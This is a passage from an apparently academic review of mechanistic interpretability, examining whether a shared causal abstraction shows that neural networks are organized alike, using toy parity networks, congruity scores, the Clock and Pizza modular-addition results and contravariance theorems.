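Saulus and colleagues also tested the method on five real networks they had trained to recognize whether a number up to a million is divisible by 6. They looked for three factors among the 96 hidden neurons. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with whether the number is even. On a measure that also detects nonlinear relationships, divisibility by 6 scored 0.55 and divisibility by 3 scored 0.32, while irrelevant properties, such as divisibility by 7, scored at most 0.14. The score for 3 is hard to interpret because the networks may have learned a shortcut that works only up to a million. The researchers left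 for future work the question of whether changing a factor changes a network's answers as predicted.

Both theorems also concern exact abstractions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that causal abstraction is a yes-or-no relation, while networks compute with real numbers, which can be closer together or further apart. For approximate abstractions, Saulus and colleagues bound the error of one learned model, but this doesn't rule out a different model with an equally small error. Méloux and colleagues warn that identifiability may depend on constraints too strong to be realistic.

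### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues argue that, whatever assumptions researchers make, they should say which kind of causal question their evidence answers. They use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and illustrate it with a language model that refuses harmful requests:

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Do certain activations go together with refusals? | Refusal can be read from this layer |
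| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changes here affect refusals under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual | On a prompt where the model complied, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have worked in this run |

Evidence from one level doesn't support claims at a higher one. For example, copying activations into a component can show that changing it is sufficient to alter the model's behaviour. This doesn't show that the component is necessary, because the output for a given prompt might have been the same without it. It also doesn't show that the component is the only one with this effect. Joshi and colleagues treat uniqueness as a separate claim that requires ruling out the alternatives.

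A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That figure depends on how the study sorted verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" into levels. The study attributes the problem more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

Counterfactuals may be less of an obstacle in neural networks than in medicine, where nobody can go back and give the same patient a different treatment. Researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed. Joshi and colleagues emphasize that it is harder to specify what should stay fixed and which concept the change represents.

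Moving up the hierarchy doesn't make an explanation unique, either. In the parity network, the three pairings all still fit even though we can answer all three kinds of question for every neuron and every input. Joshi and colleagues accept that evidence at the right level may still leave an equivalence class of explanations. They apply the same reasoning to the pragmatic approach, arguing that success on a test task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the test but fail in real use.

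### Certainty about a score

A reported IIA is an estimate from a sample of swaps, and researchers often treat it as if it were exact. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, shows how to attach a guarantee to it. Researchers first declare which inputs and which interventions the claim covers. The score then becomes an average over that population, and a standard inequality gives the number n of random swaps needed to know it to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ:

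n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an IIA accurate to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, this comes to about 18,400 swaps.

The formula holds only if researchers fix the number of swaps in advance. In practice, they often check the results as they go and stop when the score seems good enough, or focus on the kinds of swap that have failed so far. Asiaee provides intervals that remain valid in both cases. In his experiments, which included circuits for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, a version that exploits low variation in the results needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps. Some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support.

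The declared population matters as much as the sample size. If each high-level variable is swapped with probability 0.1, most tests change very little, while a probability of 0.5 gives a much more severe test. An algorithm can have a high certified score at 0.1 and a low one at 0.5.

Better statistics can eliminate rival explanations that fit almost perfectly. In the small AND network, the wrong alignment failed on one of sixteen possible swaps, and a sample of 47 random swaps has a 95% chance of including that one. But Asiaee's method evaluates one candidate at a time, together with its alignment map, and certifies only that candidate's score. Statistics also can't distinguish the three algorithms for the parity network, because all three pass every possible swap.

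## Does a shared high-level model show shared organization?

The three parity algorithms are a case of several models fitting one network. The reverse also happens, when one high-level model fits two networks. It is then tempting to conclude that the networks are organized alike, meaning that they have the same internal causal structure at some level and don't just give the same outputs. The inference goes like this:

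1. Network A fits model M.
2. Network B fits model M.
3. Therefore A and B are organized alike, at least at the level that M describes.

Inferring shared organization from a shared high-level model would be useful if the inference were sound. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva point out that researchers could study a small language model in place of a large one if they knew that both worked the same way. But if each network also fits high-level models that the other doesn't, it is much less obvious that they work the same way.

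### Two networks for parity

A comparison of two small networks illustrates the problem. The comparison and the arguments below that are based on it are this report's own, except where a source is named.

The network S1 is the parity network from earlier, which copies all three bits and then adds them up. The network S2 keeps only two things, whether bits 1 and 2 differ and what bit 3 is:

```
S1:   h1 = x1     h2 = x2     h3 = x3
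      y = 1 if h1 + h2 + h3 is odd, otherwise 0

S2:   v = |x1 − x2|     u = x3
      y = |v − u|
```

The bars stand for the absolute value, which a network can compute by summing the outputs of two ReLU neurons. Both networks give the right parity for all eight inputs.

Let M be the algorithm that first computes the XOR of bits 1 and 2 and stores it in V. V corresponds to h1 and h2 together in S1, as before, and to v in S2. M has an IIA of 1 on both networks.

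S1 also fits the algorithm that starts with bits 2 and 3, and S2 doesn't. Suppose that algorithm's variable W, the XOR of bits 2 and 3, comes from the source 001, where it is 1, and we try two different bases:

| | Base 000 | Base 110 |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's prediction | 1 | 0 |
| S1 after the swap: h1, h2, h3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| S1's output | 1 | 0 |
| S2 before the swap: v, u | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

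S2 is in the same state for both bases and receives the same replacement, so no alignment map can make it output 1 in one case and 0 in the other. S2 has four hidden states, each shared by two inputs. For every combination of a base state and a source state, the algorithm predicts 1 for two of the four input pairs and 0 for the other two. The algorithm's IIA on S2 is therefore exactly 0.5, which is chance level, under any map. The same is true of the algorithm that starts with bits 1 and 3.

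| Combines first | IIA on S1 | IIA on S2, under any map |
|---|---|---|
| Bits 1 and 2 (M) | 1 | 1, with V at v |
| Bits 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bits 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.5 |

S2 is therefore one of the networks that the theorem by Sutter and colleagues excludes, because it loses information about the input.

Trained networks with equally perfect fits can differ in a similar way. In the DAS experiments by Geiger and colleagues, BERT stored the two words themselves, much as S1 stores the bits, while the equality network seemed to represent only the relation, like S2. The parallel is not exact, because the equality network retained a little information about the objects' identities.

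### Is one shared model enough?

One view is that S1 and S2 are organized alike because M fits both, and it still does if other models fit them too. The definition of implementation that Geiger and colleagues propose supports this view. Under this definition, a system implements an algorithm if some translation from a permitted class makes the algorithm a constructive abstraction of the system. The definition doesn't require that every other algorithm lack such a translation, so two systems that implement M still have M in common if one of them also implements another algorithm.

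The high-level model that S1 and S2 share is also useful. For any base and source, swapping h1 and h2 in S1 gives the same output as swapping v in S2. Someone who knew only M and the location of V in each network could control both networks.

The trouble starts with a third network. S3 keeps whether bits 2 and 3 differ, and what bit 1 is:

```
S3:   w = |x2 − x3|     t = x1
      y = |w − t|
```

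S3 fits only the algorithm that combines bits 2 and 3 first. S1 therefore shares one algorithm with S2 and another with S3, but S2 and S3 share none of the three. If sharing one model were what made two networks the same in organization, S1 would have the same organization as both S2 and S3, but S2 and S3 would have different organizations. This is impossible, because two networks with the same organization as a third must have the same organization as each other.

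A defender can reply that sharing an organization is more like sharing a language than like being the same height, so two systems can each share one with a third without sharing one with each other. That is a fair reply, but under it S1 and S2 are alike in one respect, and the inference no longer shows that they have the same organization.

A related worry concerns what the parts of a network represent. Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for an internal state to represent a property: the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property. In S2, v seems to represent whether bits 1 and 2 differ. It carries this information, the output depends on it, and a swap can make it wrong. By the same standard, h1 and h2 represent this in S1, but h2 and h3 also represent whether bits 2 and 3 differ, and h1 and h3 represent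 whether bits 1 and 3 differ. Geiger and colleagues warn that lax rules about translations may "admit an excess of representational claims", and S1 is a small example. It would represent three relations where S2 represents one, which would be odd if the two networks had the same organization.

### Do all the models have to match?

A stricter standard avoids the problem with S3. Two systems are organized alike only if they fit exactly the same models under one fixed test, which must specify the candidate models, the permitted alignment maps, the interventions, and the score that counts as a fit. S1 fits three of the parity algorithms and S2 fits one, so they are organized differently. Under this standard, two systems that are each organized like a third are also organized like each other. The standard also reveals a real difference that the shared model hides, since S2 has lost information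 that S1 still has.

Sun and Toneva defend the reverse principle, that two algorithms are equivalent only if every network that fits one also fits the other, under a fixed class of alignments. S2 shows why it makes sense to look at more than one network. Swaps in the first hidden layer of S1 could not distinguish the three parity algorithms. But S2 fits only one of them, so by this principle that one is not equivalent to the other two.

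One objection is that whether two networks share an interpretation depends on the test. Sun and Toneva describe two extremes. If the only permitted interpretation of a network is the network itself, under a single alignment, then no network with different weights shares it. If the interpretation leaves out the steps between input and output, and any alignment is allowed, then every network that does the task shares it. Most tests fall between these extremes, and small changes to them can reverse the result.

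*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) tests whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn the same features. The features' directions differ if we compare them directly, but match if we first rotate one network's activations. The paper concludes that such networks have the same features only up to a rotation. It also predicts that tools that work on activations will transfer between networks better than tools that work on weights, once the rotation is applied.

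The stricter view may also find differences almost everywhere. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) examines ten training runs of the language model Pythia-160M, which again differ only in their random seed. All ten get between 91% and 99% of answers right on the indirect object task. The study measured how often single attention heads, and sets of heads, could carry the answer, and looked for the smallest set that succeeded at a threshold of 0.9:

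| Smallest set of heads that carries the answer | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| 1 head | 2 |
| 2 heads | 4 |
| 3 heads | 3 |
| More than 2 heads (the smallest set found has 5) | 1 |

The best single head carried the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one run and on only 23.6% in another. Differences this large between networks with the same design and training data are a good reason not to infer organization from behaviour. But the grouping depends partly on the threshold, which separates a head that succeeds on 91% of prompts from one that succeeds on 89%. All ten runs might also fit the same short algorithm, in which case whether they are organized alike would depend on whether the fixed test compares heads or algorithms.

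The view also has a practical problem. Researchers can show that two networks differ by finding one model that fits only one of them, but to show that the networks fit the same models, they would have to test every candidate. A complete list of candidates exists for toy problems and probably for little else, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* notes that nobody has a systematic method for choosing which algorithms to test.

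### Alike for what purpose?

A third view holds that two systems share organization only relative to a model and a purpose, so the question has no answer until someone specifies both. Geiger and colleagues come close to this view when they say that good explanations depend on the aims and background knowledge of the people who use them. One aim they mention is predicting what a system will do after further training, and S1 and S2 respond differently to further training.

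Suppose we keep the first hidden layer of each network fixed and retrain the rest to compute whether bits 2 and 3 differ. S1 can learn this perfectly because h2 and h3 are still there. S2 will get exactly four of the eight inputs right, however long we train it, because each of its four first-layer states is shared by two inputs with opposite answers. For example, 000 and 110 produce the same state, but bits 2 and 3 differ only in 110. So S1 and S2 are alike if we want to control the output through V, but they differ in what they could learn next.

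An engineer who wants to know how many parts a design needs, or how it could fail, would group the networks differently again. S3 is S2 with its inputs connected in another order, so the engineer would call S2 and S3 the same circuit and S1 a different one, even though S2 and S3 share none of the three algorithms.

This view also works best for networks that fit a model imperfectly, as most trained networks do. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that nearly fits the XNOR model but treats one pair of unequal objects as equal. A patched model that includes this exception would fit perfectly. They suggest that the original model may still be the better explanation, because it is simpler, or because the wider system treats the exception as a mistake and tends to correct it. A second network might also nearly fit the XNOR model but make a different mistake. Neither network fits the XNOR model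 exactly, and each fits a patched model that the other doesn't, so a test that requires exact fits would show nothing in common between them. Yet it seems right to explain why both usually succeed by saying that they share the XNOR model.

Whether two systems share organization is relative to a model and a purpose, but it isn't arbitrary. Once we have chosen the retraining task, S2 fails it whatever we prefer. This answers the obvious objection that sharing becomes too easy, since for any two systems some model and some purpose make them alike. A more serious difficulty is that some people who ask whether two systems are organized alike have no purpose in mind. Someone who wants to know whether two systems have the same kind of mind learns little from being told that it depends on the purpose.

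### A hidden fact, or no fact?

How serious a problem the rival models pose also depends on what non-uniqueness means. When several algorithms fit a network, there may be a true one that the evidence can't identify, or there may be no fact about which is true. People tend to conflate these readings, but the inference from a shared model to shared organization fails for a different reason under each.

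If there is a hidden fact about which of the rival explanations is correct, the problem is a lack of evidence. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) gives an example in which networks read bits from images of handwritten digits, and a bit can depend on either the shape of the digit or its ink. Shape and ink always agree in the images used, so a network that reads shape and one that reads ink give identical outputs. There is a fact about which property a given network reads, but a record of ordinary runs can't reveal it. The paper proves that, however long the record is, any explanation based on it mispredicts at least 36% of a certain set of interventions, on average over the observed images, for some network consistent with the record.

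Interventions do help. The paper's procedure starts with 64 candidate explanations and eliminates those that make wrong predictions. It stops when all the remaining candidates predict the same output for every intervention up to a chosen cost. If the true explanation was among the 64, these predictions also match the network's output. Several candidates may remain, but any of them can then be used to predict the effects of interventions within that range.

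If every network has a true algorithm, two networks with different true algorithms can both fit M, as S1 and S2 do. Their weights show that S1 counts the ones and checks whether the total is odd, while S2 compares bits 1 and 2 and then combines the result with bit 3. Their shared fit is some evidence that they work the same way, but in this case it is misleading. This reading is the more hopeful one because further evidence could correct the mistake.

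The reading on which there is no fact of the matter is more plausible for the narrower question of which two bits S1 combines first. S1 adds all three at once, so learning more about it wouldn't make any of the pairings the real one. On this reading, the part about S1 in "S1 and S2 both combine bits 1 and 2 first" has no definite truth value, so more research couldn't refute the claim. We could instead claim only that both networks fit M, which is true, but then the conclusion only repeats the premises.

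S1 and S2 also differ in organization. S2's weights carry out one pairing as a separate step, so there is a fact about which pairing it uses, whereas there is no such fact for S1. Testing M alone would not reveal this difference.

Several algorithms may also fit a network because it runs more than one of them, a case that none of these readings covers. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* summarizes research on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Small changes to the training setup can lead networks to learn qualitatively different algorithms, known as "Clock" and "Pizza", and some networks run several imperfect copies in parallel. If a network runs two algorithms at once, both explanations are true, nothing is hidden or indeterminate, and it would be a mistake to look for a single algorithm. Two such networks could share Clock and still rely on it to very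 different degrees.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends allowing fewer kinds of explanation when there is too little evidence to distinguish the candidates, and asking richer questions about the network when several causes are each sufficient. Neither remedy would produce a fact about which pair S1 combines first.

### How much is a fit worth as evidence?

Even if a shared fit doesn't prove that two systems are organized alike, it could still make this more likely. By standard probability theory, how much more likely depends on how often a system that works differently would have passed the same test. The sources here don't apply this reasoning to pairs of systems, though *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar recommendation, which is to compare every finding with the same method's results on a randomized network.

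Suppose we know that system A really works as M describes, and we want to know whether system B does too. B passes the test for M. The odds that B is organized like A then change as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(fit | similar) / P(fit | dissimilar).

Suppose similar systems fit M with probability 0.95. If dissimilar systems fit it with probability 0.90, the fraction is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and someone who thought the chances were even should move only from 50% to 51%. If dissimilar systems fit it with probability 0.05, the fraction is 19, and the same person should move from 50% to 95%. B's score may be identical in the two cases. The cases differ only in how other systems would have scored, which an experiment on B alone can't measure.

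Failures are also evidence. In the case with 0.90, a dissimilar system is twice as likely to fail as a similar one (0.10 against 0.05), so a failure halves the odds of similarity. When almost every system passes a test, a failure is therefore more informative than a pass.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for a broad population of trained networks, but some of the experiments described earlier suggest which tests are close to which case:

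| Test | What happened when the algorithm or variable was wrong for the network | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Large nonlinear map, names seen in training | A perfect fit to untrained Pythia models of four sizes | 0.90 |
| Large nonlinear map, networks built to use a known algorithm | The wrong algorithm fitted about as well as the right one | 0.90 |
| Rotation plus a small linear map, sums in Llama | A carry worth 1 to 9 fitted with at least 96.6% accuracy | 0.90 |
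| Linear map, networks built to use a known algorithm | The wrong algorithm had an IIA of about 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Large nonlinear map, entirely new names | No fit to the untrained 410M model | 0.05 |

The results for sums come from *Parasite Features* and the others from Sutter and colleagues. Each row is based on only a few networks, so the last column is a rough guide, not an estimate. The rows with linear maps also depend on the cut-off for a fit. At 0.95 the wrong algorithms clearly fail, but at 0.7 one of them would pass.

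The size of the network also affects how strict the test is. When Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on networks with random weights, it couldn't fit the high-level model to small networks, but it increasingly succeeded with much larger ones. A researcher who has checked the test on a small network therefore can't assume that it is equally strict for a large one.

A test that systems often fail may still be a poor one. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a version of DAS to look for a carry variable in a model that adds four-digit numbers, at two checkpoints from different stages of its later training. A swap succeeded only if the answer changed to exactly the number that the algorithm predicted. On new problems, this happened in 1.6% of cases for one checkpoint and 12.5% for the other, so real models can fail a linear test. But the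 rates were similarly low, at 3.1% and 9.4%, on the problems used to choose among the method's own runs. Perhaps the models have no such variable, or perhaps the search was too weak to find it. If networks that carry in this way passed only 10% of the time, and others 1%, a pass would still multiply the odds that a network carries in this way by 10, while a failure would reduce those odds by only about 9%.

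The hardest part is deciding which dissimilar systems to compare with. Untrained networks are convenient, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests subtler alternatives, such as randomizing only one block, applying a random rotation to a representation, or using a checkpoint from partway through training. These comparisons can show that a fit depends on what the network has learned. But when we compare two competent networks, we usually need to rule out the possibility that they have learned to do the task in different ways.

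For parity, we can calculate how strongly a perfect fit to M supports the claim that an unfamiliar network works like S2. The answer depends on what else the network might be. If the only alternative is a network like S3, the fit proves the claim, because S3 can't score above 0.5. If the only alternative is a network like S1, the fit is no evidence at all, because S1 always passes. If half of the dissimilar networks are like S1 and half are like S3, the fit doubles the odds that the network works like S2.

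Researchers can rule out S1 by testing the rival algorithms as well. A network like S2 fits M and scores 0.5 on the other two pairings, while S1 fits all three. If two networks fit M and fail the same rivals, that is much stronger evidence that they are organized alike than a shared fit to M alone. Readers can't make this comparison when a paper reports only the algorithm that worked.

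## Can networks be compared without naming the algorithm?

A complete list of rival algorithms rarely exists, so researchers could instead compare two networks directly to try to find out whether they work in the same way, without having to say what that way is.

### Telling the variants apart

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a method for this, based on its principle that two algorithms are equivalent if exactly the same networks carry them out. Nobody can list all the networks that carry out an algorithm, least of all an unknown one. Sun and Toneva therefore start with a network and change parts of it that don't matter for the task. Each change gives a variant that should still work in the same way. They compare networks A and B as follows:

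1. Make two variants of A and two of B, and record their hidden activations on the same inputs.
2. Measure the distance between two variants by how badly the best linear map predicts the activations of one from those of the other. Do this in both directions and keep the worse result.
3. Check whether a variant of A is closer to the other variant of A than to a variant of B. Then do the same starting from B.
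4. Repeat this many times. Let p be the share of rounds in which A's variant was closer to its own kind, and q the same share for B. The score, called congruity, is 1 − |p + q − 1|.

| Situation | p | q | Congruity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing distinguishes A's variants from B's | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Every variant is closer to its own kind | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A's variants are all alike, and B's lie around them in many directions | 1 | near 0 | near 1 |

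The last row shows a weakness of the score. A's and B's variants are easy to tell apart, but B's are further from each other than from A's, so the two shares cancel out. The method also works only if the network has parts that don't matter. If every part matters, the network has no variants, and an exact copy of it would get a congruity of 0, because all distances are 0 and every tie counts the same way.

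### Permutations, names and punctuation

Sun and Toneva first tried the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six algorithms begin by sorting the list, and one of these then checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates without sorting, for example by counting how many numbers in the list are smaller than each one and checking whether any count occurs twice.

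They wrote each algorithm as a program that compiles into a transformer, then trained 100 networks of various sizes to respond to interchange interventions as that transformer does. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 within the sorting family and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The 0.43 seems to include each sorting algorithm's comparison with itself. If those scores are close to 1, the average for two different sorting algorithms is only about 0.24.

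These results show that the score can distinguish known algorithms and reflect how closely they are related. But the variants came from training towards a known algorithm, so the experiment didn't test the step of deciding which parts of an unexplained network don't matter.

The experiment on the indirect object task did include this step. The researchers made ten variants of each of several GPT-2 and Pythia models by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with those heads' outputs on a sentence in which the two names were swapped. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two model families but 0.13 between them. This pattern was expected because earlier studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models.

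However, models in the same family also share their training data and most of their design, so their activations might be similar even if they solved the task differently. A stronger test would use two models from one family that are known to work differently, or two from different families that are known to work alike. There were also exceptions, such as an unusually high score between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium, which the researchers couldn't explain.

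Another experiment avoids this problem by comparing how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it names a word's part of speech. Congruity across all kinds of tokens was 0.48, which served as the baseline. It was clearly higher for closing brackets and the punctuation that ends a sentence, which depend mainly on syntax, but not for articles or prepositions. Because even this baseline is higher than the average for the sorting algorithms, a score means little without a baseline from the same setting.

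### Does this avoid the problem of non-uniqueness?

The method doesn't require researchers to choose an algorithm, but they still have to choose a level of description. Sun and Toneva prove that without a fixed level, any two networks with the same outputs would count as equivalent. In one part of the proof, they build a larger network that runs both networks side by side and averages their outputs, so both are correct abstractions of the same system. In another part, they assume that each network has a component that does nothing. An unrestricted recoding can then encode everything the first network computes in the idle component of the second.

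The level at which networks are compared depends on which changes researchers allow when they make variants. If they change only heads outside a circuit, they compare the networks at the level of that circuit. Sun and Toneva answer the objection that circuits are hard to find by pointing out that they don't need a minimal one. They need only components that make no difference when removed one at a time, which are much easier to identify.

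But this can fail when a network has redundant parts. In the OR network with two copies of one bit, each copy would seem unimportant on its own, but changing both would break the network. Chen and colleagues' two circuits for the indirect object task raise a similar problem, since most of one circuit lies outside the other. Someone who starts with one circuit may freely alter parts that someone who starts with the other would keep fixed.

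So the method replaces the choice of an algorithm with the choice of a circuit, which also may not be unique. It would be reassuring if the scores stayed the same with a different starting circuit, which researchers could check.

The paper's theorems offer less protection than they seem to. Let d be the distance between two interpretations, measured by how far apart the networks that carry them out are, and let r be the distance between the two networks' activations. The theorems state that

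(r − s) / (L + 1) ≤ d ≤ r + s + 2ω + κ₁ + κ₂.

Here, s combines the difference between the networks' outputs with the error in converting linearly between activations and outputs. L limits how strongly a change in a circuit can affect the activations, and ω is the error in recovering the circuit's state from them. Each κ is the largest distance between two networks that carry out the same interpretation.

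The left side is never above zero, because a lemma in the appendix proves, under the same assumptions, that r is never larger than s. It therefore rules nothing out, although it is meant to show that networks with very different activations can't share an interpretation. The right side is useful only if both κs are small, and a short algorithm that leaves most details unspecified will usually have a large κ. The experiments are better evidence for the method than these bounds.

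### The Clock and the Pizza

Modular addition shows how much the judgment that two networks are the "same" or "different" can depend on what researchers compare. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add the numbers 0 to 58 modulo 59. The networks place the numbers around a circle, and there are at least two ways to add them from there, including the Clock and Pizza algorithms.

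On an ordinary clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The Clock algorithm adds the angles to get 390 degrees, which is the same as 30, or one o'clock. If a network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, it has to multiply these coordinates to add the angles, since cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is at 15 degrees, about 0.26 of the way from the centre to the edge. For 6 and 7, which also add up to one o'clock, it is at 195 degrees and much further out. Both midpoints are on the same line through the centre, and doubling either angle gives 30 degrees, so each line corresponds to one answer. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the sums are 8 and 10.

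If w is the angle between consecutive numbers, the algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

```
Clock:  cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza:  |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))
```

Only the Pizza score depends on how far apart a and b are. Zhong and colleagues reduced a network with fixed, uniform attention to a single circle. The Pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variation in the output scores, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. A network with ordinary attention didn't show the same dependence on the distance between a and b, and they concluded that it used the Clock.

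When a network runs several copies of an algorithm in parallel, each copy has the numbers in a different order around its circle. The Pizza network was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% with three, because pairs of numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

For a while, Clock and Pizza were a standard example of networks learning different algorithms from the same data. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out one more abstract algorithm. In this algorithm, each circle narrows the answer down to a set of numbers that are close together on that circle, and the network picks the number on which the circles agree. At this level, Clock and Pizza are two ways to implement the same step, just as two programs can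 follow the same search procedure but store their lists differently.

Later that year, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, disputed the difference at the lower level too. They examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention, grouping all neurons that use the same circle. In the original Clock network, more than 99% of the variation in these inputs lay in a plane, where the points formed the disc of midpoints that the Pizza algorithm predicts. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with ordinary attention were almost indistinguishable from those with uniform attention. The researchers concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

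This makes modular addition a poor example of trained networks with different algorithms. But the two original networks aren't identical. Zhong and colleagues had found values of 0.17 for one and 0.85 for the other on a measure that is 0 when the correct answer's score depends only on the difference between a and b.

Another design does have a different first layer because it receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together. It keeps both positions on the circle, so its states form a torus (the surface of a ring) in four dimensions. A linear map can turn the torus into the disc, but no map can recover the torus from the disc, because different pairs of positions can have the same midpoint. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count the two designs as versions of one solution. A distance that requires linear maps in both directions, like the one in congruity, would distinguish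 them.

### When do two networks have to agree?

Separately trained networks may resemble each other because there are few ways to solve a hard task. Rosa Cao and Dan Yamins called this idea the contravariance principle in 2024. In *Contravariance Theory* (2026), Yamins and Nayebi turned it into theorems, mainly to explain why trained networks often resemble brains.

They distinguish two kinds of agreement. Two layers agree weakly if a linear map, plus a constant, converts the activations of one into those of the other. They agree strongly if their individual neurons match, apart from order and scale. Weak agreement on both sides of a nonlinear step can force strong agreement, as this example illustrates:

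```
Network A:  ReLU(x1)         ReLU(x2)
Network B:  ReLU(x1 + x2)    ReLU(x1 − x2)
```

Before the ReLUs, a linear map converts A's pair of values into B's. After them, A's activations bend where x1 or x2 is 0, while B's bend where x1 = −x2 or x1 = x2. A linear map can't move a bend, so none can convert A's activations into B's. If two networks agree weakly both before the ReLUs and in the next layer, their bends must coincide, and so must the neurons that cause them.

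This holds only for neurons used in the task, which means that some inputs switch them on, others switch them off, and their output affects the next layer. Let m be the smallest number of used neurons with which a network of this design can solve the task at a given layer, and let d be the layer's width. At least m/d of the neurons match. For example, if a layer has 1,000 neurons and the task requires at least 300, at least 30% match.

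A second theorem assumes weak agreement only at the last layer and derives strong agreement in all the earlier ones. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. They show that two networks can't normally build the same layer from different neurons in the preceding layer, then repeat the argument backward from the last layer. The theorem requires the layers to be minimal, with no redundant neurons, and excludes certain exceptional weights that a random choice would produce with probability zero.

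These are demanding assumptions. Two classifiers can give the same answers even if their last-layer scores aren't linearly related, so equal performance isn't enough to meet them. Trained weights also aren't random, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether training could favour exceptional weights.

Minimality is probably the hardest assumption to defend. The argument for it is that larger models keep improving, so much of their extra width must be useful. That is only indirect evidence, and GPT-2's backup heads suggest that real networks contain some redundancy. Narrowing or pruning layers could show how much of the width a task needs.

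Small disagreements at the end can also become large ones earlier. In the approximate version of the theorem, each step back multiplies the possible error by a constant. If the constant were 3 at each of five steps, the squared error in the bound would grow 59,049-fold. Nobody has yet calculated the constants for realistic networks.

The theory has some empirical support. Image classifiers trained from different random weights were close to linearly related just before each nonlinear step and less so after it. For transformers, the theory predicts matching neurons inside the MLPs but only weak agreement in the residual stream.

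If the theorems do apply to two networks, they let us compare the networks without naming an algorithm, even when more than one fits. For example, the parity network and a copy with its neurons reordered match neuron for neuron, so they have the same organization, even though all three ways of pairing the bits fit both.

### The same function with different representations

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, reached a less hopeful result for linear networks, which have no ReLUs and therefore no bends. Two networks that add their inputs show the problem:

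```
Network P:  h1 = x1 + x2    h2 = 0      y = h1
Network Q:  h1 = x1         h2 = x2     y = h1 + h2
```

P and Q compute the same function. Q's hidden layer predicts P's perfectly, but P's hidden layer can't predict Q's because it no longer contains the separate inputs. Changing Q's last step to y = h1 − h2 changes the function but leaves the hidden layer exactly the same. So two networks can match in their activations or in their function without matching in both.

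Braun and colleagues worked out every optimal solution for networks with two layers of weights. Many of these solutions allow almost any arrangement of the hidden states. In one, the hidden states for different inputs formed the outline of an elephant, while the network's outputs stayed the same. How well one network's hidden states could be linearly predicted from another's depended mainly on the type of solution, and much less on whether the networks computed the same function.

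Requiring a network to be robust to noise in its weights forces the hidden layer to reflect the task, but requiring good performance on new data or robustness to noise in the inputs does not. A network with one weight per layer shows why. The weights 1 and 1 compute y = x, and so do 10 and 0.1. If independent noise with a small variance v affects both weights, the expected squared error is about v·x² times the sum of their squares. This sum is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second, so the first pair is more robust. In larger networks, minimizing the same kind of error determines how similar the hidden states are for any two inputs.

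The researchers also retrained a ReLU network that classified handwritten digits until its hidden states formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted labels on the training images. This doesn't contradict the contravariance theorems, because equal labels don't guarantee linearly related scores. Other versions of the network kept exactly the same scores but contained duplicate or unused neurons, so they weren't minimal.

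The two papers differ mainly in what they expect of real networks. Yamins and Nayebi think that hard tasks probably make agreement inevitable, at least between minimal solutions. Braun and colleagues accept that training often favours small weights and so leads to similar hidden layers, but they see this as a bias of particular training methods. Noise in the weights might help show which networks are suitable for comparison. In the digit experiments, networks with rescaled, unused or duplicate neurons lost accuracy faster than the originals as noise increased, although duplication gave some protection because the noise partly averaged out.

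## What follows for functionalism about the mind?

Functionalism is the view that a state counts as a pain or a belief because of its causal role, not its material. Pain, for example, is roughly the state that bodily damage causes and that in turn causes distress and attempts to escape. A mammal and an octopus could both be in pain, even with very different nervous systems, as long as each has a state with this role. Philosophers call this possibility multiple realization, and in the 1960s Hilary Putnam used it to argue against identifying mental states with brain states.

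In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) distinguishes two views that tie the mind to computation. Computational functionalism is the view that the causal roles of mental states are part of a system's computational structure. The computational sufficiency thesis, which David Chalmers defends, is the claim that the right computational structure is enough for having a mind.

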